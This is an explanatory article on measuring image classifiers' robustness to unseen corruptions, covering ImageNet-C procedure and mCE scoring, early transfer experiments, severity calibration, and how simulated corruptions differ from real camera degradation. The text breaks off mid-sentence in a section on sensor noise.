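# Testing image classifiers on unseen corruptions: synthetic benchmarks, real camera degradation and safety

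## What corruption robustness is and how images become degraded

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "mug", "dog" or "bus". Its corruption robustness is, roughly, how often the label is still right after noise, blur, bad weather, compression or a similar fault has degraded the picture. This matters because classifiers now work on pictures from cars, hospitals and production lines, where often nobody is there to retake a bad photograph. Most tests of corruption robustness start with clean photographs and add the damage with software, and much of the research is about how well such tests can replace tests with real cameras.

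Someone photographs a coffee mug on a table by a window, and a classifier labels the picture "mug". They photograph it again at night under a weak lamp, which makes the picture grainy, and then through a lens with a greasy thumbprint on it. Finally, they send the first photograph through a messaging service that compresses it so heavily that it breaks up into visible blocks. A person would recognize the mug in all four pictures, but the classifier may get all four right or only the first. Before relying on the classifier, people need to know how often it fails on pictures like the last three, and whether the test pictures resemble those the camera in use will produce. They also need some evidence of how it handles kinds of damage that nobody thought to include in the test.

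*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy is often 30 to 40% lower on naturally degraded images than on clean ones.

### Errors, shifts and corruptions

The classifiers are neural networks, long sequences of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers using labelled pictures. Given a new picture, the network computes a score for every label and predicts the label with the highest score. The top-1 error is the share of test pictures for which that prediction is wrong. Some studies instead report top-5 accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the correct label is among the five with the highest scores.

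Much of this work uses ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) point out in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* that people chose to upload these pictures to a photo-sharing site, often picking the best of several attempts. The pictures used to train a network therefore include few bad photographs, and so does the usual test set, which consists of other pictures from the same collection.

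A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) classes corruptions as covariate shift, in which the images change but the relation between image and label does not. This matches the working definition of a corruption as a change that degrades an image without changing which object it shows.

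Drenkow and colleagues instead treat a corrupted image as a rare sample from an unchanged world, and reserve "distribution shift" for a change in the world itself. For a street-sign classifier, they count snow on one city's signs as a rare event within the original conditions, and a move to a country with different signs and a different script as a shift. The two vocabularies differ less than it seems, since an image can be both rare in the world and absent from the training set. A model can have an excellent average score on ordinary data and still fail in every snowstorm, because snowstorms are too rare to affect the average much. Detecting such failures requires a separate test that deliberately includes rare conditions.

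### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave corruption robustness its standard definition. Let $f$ be the classifier, $D$ the distribution of ordinary pictures $x$ with correct labels $y$, and $C$ a set of corruptions. Each corruption $c$ turns a picture $x$ into a degraded picture $c(x)$. Corruption robustness is then

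$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right].$$

Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy over a set of corruptions, with each corruption weighted by approximately how often it occurs in the real world. The accuracy for each corruption is the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after that corruption is applied.

A classifier's corruption robustness can depend heavily on how much weight each corruption gets. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of low-light pictures, 60% of pictures taken through a dirty lens and 40% of heavily compressed ones. With equal weights, its corruption robustness is 60%. If the weights instead match a warehouse where 80% of the degraded pictures are dark, 15% are taken through a dirty lens and 5% are heavily compressed, the figure is 75%. If the shares of dark and compressed pictures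 were swapped, the same classifier would score 45%.

The real frequencies of corruptions are hard to find. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) applies a standard engineering method to a car's camera. The method normally ranks each failure by its probability and severity, but the ranking had to be left out for lack of reference data. ImageNet-C, the synthetic benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built on their definition, gives its 15 corruption types equal weight. Such a score is an average over a chosen list of corruptions, and it estimates performance in a particular place only to the extent that the list and the weights fit that place.

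Adversarial testing, the better-known branch of robustness research, looks for the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the quantity of interest there as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

where $\delta$ is an alteration added to the pixels, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size and $b$ is a small budget that it may not exceed. An attacker, or a tester playing the attacker, searches for the alteration that does most harm to this particular classifier. Fog and grease are not fitted to any classifier. On the other hand they respect no budget, and may change every pixel a great deal.

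Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy cannot replace each other. A classifier might be right 90% of the time on nineteen of twenty equally common corruptions and never on the twentieth. Its average would be 85.5%, but it would be useless to anyone who works where the twentieth corruption is common. Reporting the accuracy for each corruption, and the lowest of them, would reveal this failure and requires no extra testing. Conversely, a network that an attacker can fool may cope well with ordinary damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defence that attackers had already defeated still made a network's predictions considerably steadier under common small disturbances.

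### Four stages at which an image can go wrong

A chain of physical and computational steps turns an object into the image a classifier receives, and each step can degrade that image. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) divides the chain into four stages, building on a causal model by Drenkow and colleagues.

The environment is the first source of degradation. Fog or falling snow between the object and the camera can hide part of the scene, and at dusk there is little light.

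The lens then focuses the light on the sensor, a chip with millions of tiny receivers. These receivers register only brightness, so a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, called the Bayer filter, lets one colour through to each. Each receiver builds up an electrical charge in proportion to the light that hits it, and a converter turns the charge into a number. The resulting table of numbers is the raw file. The picture blurs if the lens is out of focus or the camera moves during the exposure. In weak light the sensor adds noise, which appears as grain in the night-time photograph of the mug.

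An image signal processor (ISP) turns the raw file into a viewable picture. It estimates the two missing colours at each point from the neighbouring points, which is called demosaicing. It also reduces noise, sharpens edges and corrects lens distortion. An error in its white balance tints the whole picture. A codec then compresses the result, usually by discarding detail. Strong JPEG compression leaves the blocks that spoiled the picture of the mug in the messaging service.

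Transfer and system faults are the last source of degradation. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, mention lost network packets, which can leave whole regions of an image missing. A faulty memory chip or a damaged cable between camera and computer can scramble the image. Ceccarelli and Secci also list camera failures that produce no image at all, such as water getting into the camera body. A classifier's accuracy is irrelevant to these failures, so the surrounding system has to catch them.

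The borders between stages are partly a matter of convention, as Becker and colleagues admit. For example, dirt on the lens could belong to either of two stages, because they list "lens obstruction" under optics when they sort one set of camera failures, but dirt and droplets under environment in their general scheme. One cause may also affect several stages. In a dark room, the weak light makes the sensor's noise more prominent, and the processor's noise reduction may then smear fine detail.

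Still, the division is useful because similar-looking damage can have different causes. An out-of-focus lens, a moving camera and excessive noise filtering all produce what a person would call blur. Becker and colleagues warn that a system may withstand the "Gaussian blur" of a software benchmark but fail on blur from motion or poor focus.

### Why tests use unseen corruptions

Training a classifier on every corruption in the test would raise its score, but the score would then measure how well the classifier handles corruptions it was trained on. That may be enough in a closed setting with a short, known list of faults. In other settings the list is open-ended, and a lens can get dirty in ways that no training set covers.

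Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted their benchmark to measure performance on novel corruptions. They note that people cope easily with a photo filter they have never seen. Their protocol discourages training on the test corruptions and requires researchers to disclose it if they do, but it permits training with other distortions and the usual random cropping and mirroring. Wang and colleagues include in the definition the condition that the training data contain none of the corruptions in $C$. An unseen, or held-out, corruption is one that the developers used neither to train the model nor to choose between candidate models, since picking the model that does best on fog also tunes the result to fog, though less than training on fog would.

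All this would matter little if practice on one corruption carried over to the rest. Three early studies tested whether it does.

### Early experiments on training with one distortion

Vasiljevic and colleagues studied only blur. They took VGG-16, a standard network of the time trained on mostly sharp ImageNet pictures, and briefly trained it further ("fine-tuned" it) on pictures they had blurred with software. A disk-shaped smear imitated poor focus, a straight line imitated steady motion, and random curved paths imitated the shake of a hand-held camera. They then tested each fine-tuned network on all three types of blur. The table gives some of their results.

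| Test pictures (top-5 accuracy, %) | Original network | Fine-tuned on sharp pictures and four strengths of defocus | Fine-tuned on sharp pictures and camera shake | Fine-tuned on heavy defocus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 16.1 |
| Moderate defocus | 81.5 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 67.0 |
| Heavy defocus | 61.0 | 87.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 88.8 | 60.5 |
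| Horizontal motion | 83.3 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 28.0 |

The last column shows that a network fine-tuned only on heavy defocus became very good at heavy defocus but almost useless on sharp photographs. Including sharp photographs in the training prevented this failure. Training on camera shake improved performance on every other blur in the table, while training on defocus helped with camera shake but slightly hurt performance on straight-line motion. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite the study as finding that training on one type of blur is not enough to generalise to others, which is fair for defocus and motion but too pessimistic for camera shake.

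Robustness transfers poorly between noise and blur, since noise adds fine detail to an image and blur removes it. In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Dodge and Karam fine-tuned copies of VGG-16 on either noise or blur, leaving half of each training batch clean. They scored each copy by its accuracy across a range of distortion strengths, with 1.00 meaning no errors at any strength. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, noise training raised the noise score from 0.52 to 0.77 but the blur score only from 0.28 to 0.30. Blur training raised the blur score to 0.67 and lowered the noise score to 0.49. Across this and three other image datasets, networks gained between 0.20 and 0.39 on the distortion they were trained on, while their scores on the other changed by between −0.03 and +0.05. A single network trained on both distortions did nearly as well on each as the network trained on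 that distortion alone (0.77 on noise and 0.63 on blur for the ImageNet subset), so the poor transfer was not due to a lack of capacity.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested whether networks trained on one corruption could handle another that looks much like it. Uniform noise adds a random amount, within fixed bounds, to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of the pixels black or white. They trained networks from scratch to sort pictures into 16 everyday categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. A network trained on either noise performed close to chance on the other. Networks trained on eight distortions at once, with one of the two noises left out, reached high accuracy on all eight but only 11 to 14% on the missing one, whereas a network trained specifically on that noise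 exceeded 70%.

Two of these three research groups also tested people, and their results seem to conflict. Dodge and Karam found that people did much better than networks, even networks fine-tuned on the same distortion. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, the specialist networks beat people by a large margin. Differences in experimental design probably explain much of this disagreement. Dodge and Karam had only 25 training pictures for each of ten dog breeds, and they let people take their time. Geirhos and colleagues trained on a much larger set and showed people each picture for a fifth of a second. In both studies, however, the networks of that period did worse than people on distortions outside their training.

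Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) showed in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that training with carefully tuned Gaussian and speckle noise generalises surprisingly well to unseen corruptions, and matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruption types in that benchmark, so part of any gain is on a corruption the network was trained on, and only the other types can support the claim about unseen corruptions. Even so, the failures of 2016 to 2018 were specific to particular training recipes and do not establish a general rule.

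*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 vision models and 19 people on six deliberately strange distortions, and found that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers.

### Synthetic, unseen and severe

Robustness to unseen corruptions is a separate claim from robustness to bad cameras or to very bad pictures. A corruption is synthetic if software applied it to a finished picture, and real if it arose in a camera while the camera captured, processed or sent one. Some work falls in between, such as *RAW-Adapter* (2025), which adds simulated damage to the raw sensor data before the processing stage. Whether a corruption is unseen depends on which corruptions the classifier has already been exposed to, so fog in a photograph can be an unseen corruption for one network but not for another.

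A corruption can be real or synthetic, and seen or unseen in training, in any combination. Li and colleagues found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION-400M, a huge collection of web images on which developers train large models. Training on that collection exposes a network to genuine camera blur, so for that network such blur is both real and seen. One of the distortions in LAION-C, which rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures in matching colours, is synthetic and very probably unseen. A good score on the mosaic is evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar corruptions, but only weak evidence that it can handle photographs taken through a greasy lens.

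Benchmarks usually number the severity of a corruption, meaning its strength, from 1 to 5. The same level can do different amounts of damage in different software, and a higher level does not always do more damage. Becker and colleagues measured the damage with LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference on which 0 means no difference. "Gaussian blur" at level 1 scored 0.171 in the software that follows ImageNet-C and 0.000 in a second package, where it left the image unchanged. In the first package, changing the colour saturation did less damage at level 3 than at level 1.

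Whether a corruption counts as unseen also depends on its strength. When Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned a network on sharp and moderately defocused images, its accuracy on heavily defocused images rose by only 6 percentage points, compared with 27 for a network trained on heavy defocus. If a test report names only the type of corruption, readers can't tell whether the network had also been trained on that strength.

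The definition of a corruption becomes hard to apply at the top of the severity scale. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses ImageNet-C pictures for another purpose, omits level 5 because the damage often hides the object. A wrong label isn't evidence of a weak classifier if nobody could tell from the picture that it shows, for example, a mug.

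## Running and scoring a synthetic corruption test

Most studies of corruption robustness report a score on ImageNet-C, and the benchmark's procedure also works for other collections of labelled images. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, which is usually used as the test set.

1. Take a trained classifier and leave it unchanged from here on. It may have learned from the ImageNet training set and any other data, but it should not have learned from the test corruptions.
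2. Run it on the clean validation pictures and record the top-1 error. This is the clean error.
3. Apply 15 types of corruption to every validation picture, each at 5 severities, or download the ready-made files.
4. Run the classifier on the 75 damaged copies of the validation set, 3.75 million pictures in all, and record the top-1 error on each copy.
5. Combine the 75 error rates, first over the severities of each corruption and then over the corruptions.

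For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions that do not count towards the score.

The 15 corruption types fall into four families. The table lists them with the error rates of two older networks, AlexNet (2012) and ResNet-50 (2015), averaged over the five severities. The ResNet-50 figures come from rounded published ratios and may be off by about half a percentage point.

| Family | Corruption | What it imitates | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 error (%) |
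|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Grain in low light | 88.6 | 71 |
| Noise | Shot noise | Random variation in the arriving light | 89.4 | 73 |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors | 92.3 | 77 |
| Blur | Defocus | A lens out of focus | 82.0 | 62 |
| Blur | Frosted glass | A view through frosted glass | 82.6 | 74 |
| Blur | Motion | A camera moving quickly | 78.6 | 61 |
| Blur | Zoom | A camera rushing towards the object | 79.8 | 64 |
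| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | 86.7 | 68 |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | 82.7 | 62 |
| Weather | Fog | Fog | 81.9 | 54 |
| Weather | Brightness | Changing daylight | 56.5 | 32 |
| Digital | Contrast | Unusual lighting | 85.3 | 61 |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | Stretching of small image regions | 64.6 | 55 |
| Digital | Pixelation | Enlargement of a small picture | 71.8 | 55 |
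| Digital | JPEG | Lossy compression | 60.7 | 47 |

Many of the corruptions are partly random, because real damage varies even at a fixed strength. For example, the software generates a new fog pattern for every image.

### From 75 error rates to one score

Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and let $T_c^f=E_{1,c}^f+\dots+E_{5,c}^f$ be the total over the five severities. The corruption error (CE) divides the classifier's errors by those of a baseline network, which in ImageNet-C is AlexNet:

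$$\text{CE}_c^f=\frac{T_c^f}{T_c^{\text{AlexNet}}},\qquad \text{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c^f.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 ratios, usually written as a percentage. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by a baseline because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, hides an object more often than a change in brightness does. They add that any baseline would work. The mCE equals the classifier's average error rate if the baseline is an imaginary classifier that is always wrong.

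A second score, the relative corruption error, measures how much the corruption adds to the errors that the classifier already makes on clean pictures:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

The relative mCE averages this ratio over the 15 types. The clean error has to be subtracted at each of the five severities. The original paper prints the formula without the inner brackets, so a reader could easily subtract it only once, but the published results match five subtractions. On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises from 23.9% to about 70.9%, and AlexNet's from 43.5% to 88.6%. The ratio of the two increases is 104%, the published value, whereas a single subtraction would give 83%.

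The two scores can differ considerably for the same classifier. Suppose a classifier gets 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% of the images wrong at the five severities of one corruption, and the baseline gets 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% wrong. The errors add up to 200 and 300, so the corruption error is 67%. If the clean errors are 10% for the classifier and 30% for the baseline, subtracting them leaves increases of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points for both networks, so the relative corruption error is 100%.

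The classifier is 20 points better than the baseline at every severity, but it was already 20 points better on clean pictures. The corruption error includes that advantage, and the relative corruption error removes it. Someone choosing a classifier to use will care more about the corruption error, since a wrong label does the same harm whatever its cause. The relative corruption error is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method made a network more resistant to corruption or just more accurate in general. It differs from effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on shifted data with the accuracy expected from its performance on clean data.

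The relative score also has weaknesses. A classifier that is wrong on 90% of clean pictures and 92% of corrupted ones would get an excellent relative score, because its error is already too high to rise much. The ratio is also unstable when a corruption adds little to the baseline's error. JPEG compression adds only 17 points to AlexNet's error, and SqueezeNet, a small network in the 2019 comparison, has a relative corruption error of 229% on it. Including JPEG compression raises SqueezeNet's relative mCE from about 110% to 118%.

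### Scores then and now

In the 2019 results, ResNet-50 had a much lower mCE than AlexNet (76.7% against 100%) but a slightly higher relative mCE (105.0% against 100%). Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness itself had barely changed between the two designs, and that better accuracy explained most of the improvement. This pattern did not hold for ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, which had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

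Current models do far better. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a vision model of the same name and compares it with other large pretrained networks. The table lists some of the paper's scores under the two historical ones.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 |
| Franca | 15.2 | 40.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 12.1 | 33.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 10.9 | 30.0 |
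| DINOv2 | 12.7 | 24.1 |
| PEcore | 10.7 | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 11.6 | 19.6 |

If the baseline is AlexNet, as is usual, DINOv3's score corresponds to an average error of roughly 15 or 16% on the corrupted pictures. That is about 4 points above its clean error, whereas ResNet-50's error rose by 37 points. Clean accuracy alone does not explain the differences among the newer models, because DINOv2 makes more mistakes than SigLIP 2 on clean pictures but has a clearly lower mCE.

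The old and new rows differ in more than the network. The newer models had learned from very large image collections, which may have contained similar damage. The evaluators kept each network fixed, trained only a final layer on ImageNet, and used inputs 448 or 512 pixels wide. DINOv3 also has almost 7 billion parameters. Much smaller networks still score considerably worse. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports 42.5 for a network with 57 million parameters and 42.6 for one with 99 million, where lower is better.

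### Misreading an mCE

The most common misreading of mCE is to treat it as an error rate. mCE measures a classifier's errors relative to AlexNet's, so AlexNet scores 100% even though it misclassifies about 79% of the corrupted pictures. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% corresponds to an average error of about 61%. Unlike an error rate, mCE can exceed 100%, and SqueezeNet's is 104.4%.

Dividing by the baseline also changes how much each mistake counts. One extra percentage point of error on brightness adds 1.8 points to the brightness corruption error, while one on impulse noise adds 1.1 to the impulse noise corruption error, because AlexNet's error was much lower on brightness. The benchmark weights the 15 ratios equally, so a mistake on brightness raises the final score more than a mistake on impulse noise.

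mCE scores are comparable only if they use the same baseline, so a score from *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) can't be compared with one from ImageNet-C. *VLM-RobustBench* tests models that answer questions about pictures, and computes an mCE for each of two question sets. The baseline for each set is the model with the lowest accuracy on undamaged pictures. This is Gemma-3-12B on the easier set, with 85.3% accuracy, and Molmo2-8B on the harder set, with 31.2%. The scores on the harder set all lie between 85% and 102%, partly because a baseline that gets more than two thirds of the questions about undamaged pictures wrong leaves little room for a ratio above 100%.

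### Files, software and image size

The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out. This damage can greatly reduce accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) tested a network trained with Gaussian noise on the strongest level of the same noise. The network classified 57% of the pictures correctly when the software added the noise in memory, just before classification, but only 10% of the released JPEGs, although people can hardly see the difference.

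The compression also changed the measured effect of noise training. Averaged over the five severities, noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3 to 67.5% on images corrupted in memory, but only from 36.6 to 40.3% on the released files. On light fog, it lowered accuracy by 2 points on the in-memory images but raised it by 1.6 points on the released files.

Real photographs usually go through JPEG compression too, so the released files are a reasonable test. They are also the right choice for comparison with other scores from the same files. Testers can isolate the effect of noise by adding it in memory or saving the pictures in a lossless format. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) lists in-memory and on-disk versions of corruptions such as "gaussian noise" separately. Its in-memory versions also use new GPU code, which is another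 possible source of differences.

Some studies call a modified test ImageNet-C. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 and uses 19 corruptions, including the four meant for tuning. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also uses 19 and tests random samples of 100,000 pictures at each severity. Samples that large give a reliable average, but over a different set of corruptions from the original test. Leaving out a severity level can change the score more. In the 2019 in-memory results, an ordinary Inception network averages 45% accuracy over the five levels of the contrast corruption and 54% without the hardest level.

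Image size also matters. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, found that results on 32 by 32 pixel images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. Scaling the corruption with the image solves only part of the problem. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested software that finds people in drone photographs, and made the length of the motion blur proportional to the image width. The strongest blur was 100 pixels long in one collection and 16 in the other, but most people were of similar size in pixels in both, so the same severity blurred people across about six times as many pixels in the first collection.

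### An average can hide a disaster

The 2019 noise study also used CIFAR-10-C, a small-image version of the benchmark with ten classes. Training with mild Gaussian noise raised average accuracy across the corruptions, excluding Gaussian noise, from 76.3% to 81.2%. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 59.3% to 91.8%, but accuracy on the strongest contrast corruption fell from 85.7% to 19.4%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

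Choosing by the overall average alone would favor the noise-trained network, which would be a bad mistake for a camera that often works in haze. The network's accuracy at the hardest level of the contrast corruption is also well below its 58.9% average for that corruption, because the average includes the mildest level, where it was still right on 90.5% of the pictures.

### What the severity numbers mean

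Severity levels are program settings, such as blur width or noise strength, so two corruptions at the same level may damage an image by different amounts. To measure the damage, Becker and colleagues applied 59 corruptions from three software sources to photographs from COCO, a collection for testing object detectors, and compared each corrupted photograph with its original in three ways.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the pictures pixel by pixel. If $M$ is the highest possible pixel value and MSE the mean squared difference between the two pictures, then

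$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is measured in decibels, and a lower value means more damage. At 20 decibels, the typical pixel is off by a tenth of the full brightness range. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the original and corrupted pictures for brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 if the pictures are identical. LPIPS feeds both pictures to a trained neural network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ.

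The next table shows some of these measurements alongside the accuracy of the ordinary Inception network from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested in memory. The measurements and the accuracies come from different photographs, so the comparison is approximate.

| Severity | Fog: PSNR | Fog: LPIPS | Fog: accuracy (%) | Contrast: PSNR | Contrast: LPIPS | Contrast: accuracy (%) |
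|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 | 0.206 | 67.3 | 16.9 | 0.171 | 68.2 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 0.255 | 63.8 | 15.6 | 0.242 | 63.4 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 0.311 | 59.5 | 14.4 | 0.339 | 53.9 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 0.340 | 58.1 | 13.4 | 0.489 | 30.7 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 0.404 | 51.0 | 12.9 | 0.598 | 9.7 |

At level 1, the network finds fog and low contrast about equally hard, but at level 5 it classifies half of the foggy pictures correctly and fewer than a tenth of the low-contrast ones. The drop in accuracy from one level to the next also varies. Between levels 3 and 4, it is 23 points for contrast and less than 2 for fog.

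The levels of the elastic transformation are out of order, like those of colour saturation. Its LPIPS is 0.424 at level 1 and 0.207 at level 3, because some of the lower levels shift parts of the picture further than the higher ones do. If a classifier's accuracy rises at level 3, it is probably because the pictures are easier.

Measurement can also expose software faults. In the second package that Becker and colleagues examined, "colour shift" and "quantization" left the pictures unchanged at all five levels, so any classifier would have passed. JPEG compression at level 1 measured 4.9 decibels in that package and 28.1 in the ImageNet-C version. A value as low as 4.9 suggests a fault in the program or the measurement rather than strong compression.

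The SSIM figures also need caution, because the two packages' values are probably not on the same scale. The strongest Gaussian blur has nearly the same PSNR and LPIPS in both packages, but 1 − SSIM is 0.032 in one and 0.393 in the other.

None of the three measures reliably predicts how hard a picture is for a classifier, and Becker and colleagues do not claim that they do. Fog at level 2 and contrast at level 5 have the same PSNR, but the Inception network's accuracy is 63.8% on the fog and 9.7% on the contrast. LPIPS does better on this pair but fails on others. Averaged over the five levels, pixelation has a lower LPIPS than fog (0.22 against 0.30), yet the network correctly classifies 43% of the pixelated pictures and 60% of the foggy ones.

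Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network*, tested whether four quality scores that need no clean original could predict if three classifiers would label each ImageNet-C picture correctly. The predictions scored between 0.48 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measuring the damage is still a good way to check and describe a test, but only running classifiers on a severity level shows how difficult it is.

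### Rankings that change with severity

The best classifier at one severity may not be the best at another. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) studied this with generated images. It covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 kinds of change (six weather conditions, such as snow and fog, and eight styles, such as cartoon and painting). For each class and change, the researchers trained a small add-on to the image generator. Giving the add-on more weight makes the change more severe, for example by thickening the snow, while the object keeps roughly the same shape. An automatic filter then removed images that no longer showed the right class, and human viewers found that about 1% of the remaining images were still wrong.

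They tested more than 40 classifiers on the resulting 192,168 pictures. Among five network designs of similar size, a standard vision transformer lost the least accuracy when the painting style was weak but did worst when it was strong. Averaged over all changes and strengths, it had the worst relative corruption error of the five, 0.93 compared with 0.57 for the best. For the cartoon style, the five designs ranked in the same order at every strength.

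Dünkel and colleagues also recorded the strength at which a classifier first mislabels each picture, which they call the failure point. Failures accumulated gradually as the snow got heavier, but many occurred at about the same strength of the cartoon style, perhaps because the classifiers began predicting the ImageNet class "comic book".

Painting styles differ from camera damage, and generated pictures may have oddities of their own. Dünkel and colleagues also counted two models as tied only if their one-standard-error ranges overlapped, so chance may explain some of the smaller changes in rank. But rankings also change with severity under ordinary corruptions. On the released ImageNet-C files, the noise-trained Inception network from 2019 beat the ordinary one on contrast levels 1 and 2 (57.3% against 55.6% at level 2) and lost to it on levels 4 and 5 (13.1% against 16.2% at level 4).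 Which network is better depends on how poor the contrast will be in use, and an average over the five levels doesn't show this. Dünkel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at each level instead of a single average.

### What to report

Someone else should be able to repeat the test and recalculate the scores. For that, a report needs to list:

- the exact classifier, its training data and augmentation, and any test corruption that its developers used in training or model selection;
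- the clean error and the number of test pictures;
- the corruption software and its version, with the actual settings behind each severity level;
- the image size at which the software applied the corruption, any later resizing, and whether the pictures were saved as JPEGs;
- the error for every corruption at every severity, with the worst result pointed out;
- the baseline network and its error rates, if the report gives an mCE;
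- the measured damage at each level, with the settings of the measures;
- any departure from the standard procedure, such as missing levels or a random sample of pictures.

Random corruptions need to be generated in a way that lets anyone recreate exactly the same test set. Vinaykumar and Kamasani do this by deriving the random numbers for each picture from its name, the corruption, the severity and one fixed starting number. They also store the code version with every result and calculate error ranges by resampling the test pictures 1,000 times. These ranges reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test pictures. Showing that one training method is better than another also requires training each network several times, because two runs of the same method can produce networks with different scores.

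## How simulated corruptions differ from real camera degradation

ImageNet-C starts from finished photographs, so its software has to imitate the effects of light, glass and electronics by changing pixel values. Such changes cannot recover information that the camera failed to record, as Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*. How much this matters depends on the corruption. JPEG compression in a benchmark is almost the same operation as in a camera, but realistic fog depends on how far each object is from the camera, which a finished photograph doesn't record.

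### Listing what a camera will meet

Likely degradations can be listed by going through the four stages from scene to file in order. For cars, a starting point is *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), which sorts sensor faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, plus "synergistic" faults, in which several causes act together. The accompanying free toolkit has 41 routines that imitate camera faults, with four strength levels. Calibration faults are easy to overlook because a camera may still take sharp pictures after heat or vibration has shifted it slightly.

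Becker and colleagues recommend recording the cause of each degradation as well as its visible effect, because the cause determines which factors affect the degradation's strength. Defocus depends on the aperture, the focus setting and the object's distance, motion blur depends on movement during the exposure, and smoothing by the ISP depends on the ISP's program. Drenkow and colleagues suggest collecting the time of day, the location and the sensor's calibration data along with the images. These records help to check assumptions about how often each degradation occurs.

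The tester then needs to find out, for each entry, what its strength depends on and whether a finished picture contains that information. A simulation will probably be good if software can perform the same operation as the camera, at the same point in the chain and with the same inputs. The table applies this test to an outdoor loading-dock camera that sends its pictures over a wireless link.

| Degradation | Its strength depends on | Besides the finished picture, a faithful simulation needs |
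|---|---|---|
| Fog | Density, distance of the object, light sources | Distances in the scene |
| Defocus | Distance, aperture, focus setting | Distances in the scene |
| Motion blur | Speed, distance, exposure time | Distances and movements |
| Lens aberrations | Lens design, colour, position in the frame | The lens design or measurements of the lens |
| Sensor noise | Light, exposure time, gain | Raw data and noise measurements |
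| Detail lost to noise reduction | Noise level, ISP settings | Raw data and the ISP's program |
| Dirt on the lens | Shape and position of the dirt, aperture, direction of the light | Sample photographs through dirty lenses |
| Dead pixels | Age and heat | Raw data and the ISP's program |
| JPEG compression | Quality setting | Nothing |
| Lost packets | Codec, quality of the link | The codec |

### Noise

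Light reaches a sensor as separate photons that arrive at random moments. If a receiver collects $N$ photons on average, the count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

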